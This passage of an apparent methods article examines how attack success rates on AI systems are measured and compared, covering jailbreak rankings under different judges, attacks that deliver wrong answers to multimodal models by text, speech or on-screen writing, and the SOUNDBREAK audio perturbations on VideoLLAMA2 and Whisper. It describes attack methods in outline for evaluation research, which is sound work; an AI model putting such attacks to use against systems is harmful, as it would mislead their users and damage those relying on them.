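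Ranking attacks avoids comparing the levels of their success rates, but ranks can be just as unstable. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight jailbreaks on the same requests and models with three judges, so their results allow a check within a single field. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is about 0.77 between keyword matching and the trained classifier, but about −0.45 between keyword matching and the language-model judge. Changing the judge can therefore partly reverse the order of the jailbreaks, and rankings of attacks from different fields need at least as much caution.

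### One model, several kinds of input

Some models accept text, sound and images, so researchers can attack the same model by each route. Chen and Ghadiyaram kept the question and the wrong answer fixed, and delivered that answer in the text prompt, in speech or as writing on the screen. A program checked the model's answers, so no judge's opinion was involved. The success rates on WorldSense were:

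| Model | Text prompt | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.90% | 60.57% | 73.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.64% | 48.33% | 49.82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.82% | 43.41% | 56.72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.56% | 32.18% | 41.01% |

Attacks through speech succeeded least often on three of the four models, but on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite they clearly succeeded more often than the text prompt. Even on this one benchmark, then, speech was not always less effective than text.

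This is the fairest of the comparisons between kinds of input, though some differences remain. The speech played at twice its normal volume and repeated throughout the clip, which has no obvious equivalent for on-screen text. The success rate also depends on the choice of voice. At normal volume, three speech synthesisers produced success rates between 29% and 39% against Qwen2.5-Omni on MMA-Bench's questions about sound. This spread is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between speech and on-screen text on the same questions.

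A low success rate may also mean that the model can't understand the input. The speech attack hardly affected the older model PandaGPT, whose rate on WorldSense rose only from 25.27% to 25.75%. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech, not to robustness. Researchers therefore need to check that a model understands ordinary speech before they interpret its resistance to spoken attacks.

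*The Alignment Curse* (2026) applies a similar design to jailbreaks. It compares text attacks, the same attacks converted to audio, and attacks designed for audio, using black-box access to the same models. It also tests the case where an attacker can send only audio, since someone speaking to a device may have no keyboard. Studies like these can show which kind of attack works best on a given model, but not whether speech recognisers are easier to attack than image classifiers, because those are separate systems with separate tasks.

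### The same sound on different systems

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) kept the perturbation the same and changed the system. They attacked VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos, by altering only the sound. With full knowledge of the model, they trained a single ten-second sound that repeats for the length of each clip. An attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

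They tried six losses and a combination of all six, then tested the same sounds on Whisper with recordings from audiobooks. The loudness column uses a version of the signal-to-noise ratio that ignores overall volume:

| What the search aimed to do | Multiple-choice questions (AVQA) | Descriptions of videos (AVSD) | Whisper | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less likely | 10.27% | 50.43% | 98.20% | −11.48 dB |
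| Change the sound encoder's output | 89.12% | 57.03% | 97.38% | −1.77 dB |
| Reduce attention to the images | 18.72% | 49.34% | 17.99% | −1.02 dB |
| Change the model's internal states | 15.13% | 41.53% | 7.37% | 0.56 dB |
| All six aims combined | 96.03% | 59.48% | 66.88% | −6.23 dB |

The sound in the top row was the least successful on the multiple-choice questions and the most successful on Whisper. It was also loud, with about 14 times the energy of the original audio. Any noise that loud might ruin a transcript, so without a test of ordinary noise at the same loudness, the 98.20% result is weak evidence that the attack itself transfers.

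Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion, but their figures only partly support this. The sound that targets the encoder succeeded far more often on Whisper than the combined sound, even though it is more than 4 dB quieter. The sound that reduces attention to the images is less than 1 dB quieter than the one that targets the encoder, but it succeeded only 18% of the time.

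The loudness figures also suggest that some of these attacks may be less subtle than described. Hussain and colleagues rely partly on LPIPS, a measure of image similarity that they apply to pictures of the sound's spectrum. The encoder attack causes little distortion by this measure, yet its noise has 1.5 times the energy of the original audio. Using a measure from image research therefore didn't make the perturbation limits comparable.

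Success on AVSD, where a language model judges free descriptions, is between 42% and 59% for every sound in the table, while success on the multiple-choice questions ranges from 10% to 96%. Some of the AVSD successes may not be due to the attack, because a new description of the same video can contain a new mistake. Describing each unaltered video twice would show how often this happens without an attack.

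There is less evidence on transfer between multimodal models. Hussain and colleagues tested it with the loss in the top row, whose success rate fell from 10.27% on VideoLLAMA2 to 4.61% and 3.62% on two Qwen models. Because the rate started so low, it could not fall by much. With longer training on more data, the same loss reached 93.15% on VideoLLAMA2, and a transfer test with that version would be much more informative.

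### When one success or one number is enough

Some uses of attacks don't require comparing success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing that serves as an "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common they are. If a sound from a loudspeaker unlocks a door once, the manufacturer has a flaw to fix whether the success rate is 9% or 90%. Nguyen and colleagues add that one success doesn't show how consistently an attack works or how much effort it takes, so a buyer can't use it to judge which of two locks is safer.

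A simple shared measure can also be useful, because most users won't read a threat model. The attack success rate is familiar and easy to interpret, as the MLCommons researchers pointed out. That is a good reason to run one standard test on several similar systems, but not to rank a speech recogniser against an image classifier, because people are more likely to believe an invalid comparison when it uses a familiar number.

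An organisation that uses both systems can compare them by the damage it expects:

expected damage per month = attempts per month × success rate per attempt × average damage per success

Suppose attackers target a voice-controlled lock twice a month, succeed 9% of the time and cause $5,000 of damage with each success. The expected damage is $900 a month. If they send 1,000 altered images a month to a content filter, succeed 93% of the time and cause 50 cents of damage with each success, the expected damage is $465 a month. The attack on the lock does about twice the damage with about a tenth of the success rate. The two results can be compared because both estimate dollars lost per month. These estimates are hard to make because few organisations know how often attackers try or what a success costs, and the success rates have to come from attacks like the ones they face.

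### What to report

Other researchers can reuse a success rate only if they know which probability it estimates and how well. Here is what a report needs to state, with a made-up attack on a speech recogniser as the example:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Success condition | Exact match with the target phrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation |
| How the researchers decide whether it is met | A program compares the texts (for a judge: its error rates for each system and attack) |
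| Goals and their selection | 200 random recordings, each with a different household command, none excluded |
| Denominator and attempts | 200 goals, one playback each |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Full knowledge of the recogniser, no access to the room |
| Cases used to prepare the attack | The same 200 recordings, with a separate perturbation for each |
| Perturbation limit and what people notice | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB; listeners report noise in 23% of altered clips and 19% of clean ones |
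| Effort, including failures | 5,000 search steps and ten minutes of computing per recording |
| Baseline | No successes with clean recordings or with random noise of the same loudness |
| System | Model version, decoder, numerical precision and defences |
| Delivery | Portable loudspeaker one metre from a laptop in a quiet office |
| Result | 186 of 200, or 93% (95% interval 89% to 96%) |

Researchers who repeat an evaluation also need to say how many of the repeats must succeed for an attack to count as successful. *The Great Pretender* includes this number with the rate.

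Studies should also report accuracy with and without the attack, partly because the comparison can expose mistakes. In *SOUNDBREAK*, the model answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before the attack. If an attack turned 18.72% of those correct answers into wrong ones, accuracy afterwards could be at most 82.1%, even if every answer that was originally wrong became right. But the paper gives 92.0% for the attack that reduces attention to the images. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sets of questions.

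The most useful thing to publish is the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. The researchers had to run new experiments because existing records weren't detailed enough. With the transcript from every playback, others could recalculate the rate using a looser definition of a match, a different number of attempts or only the recordings that the recogniser originally transcribed correctly.
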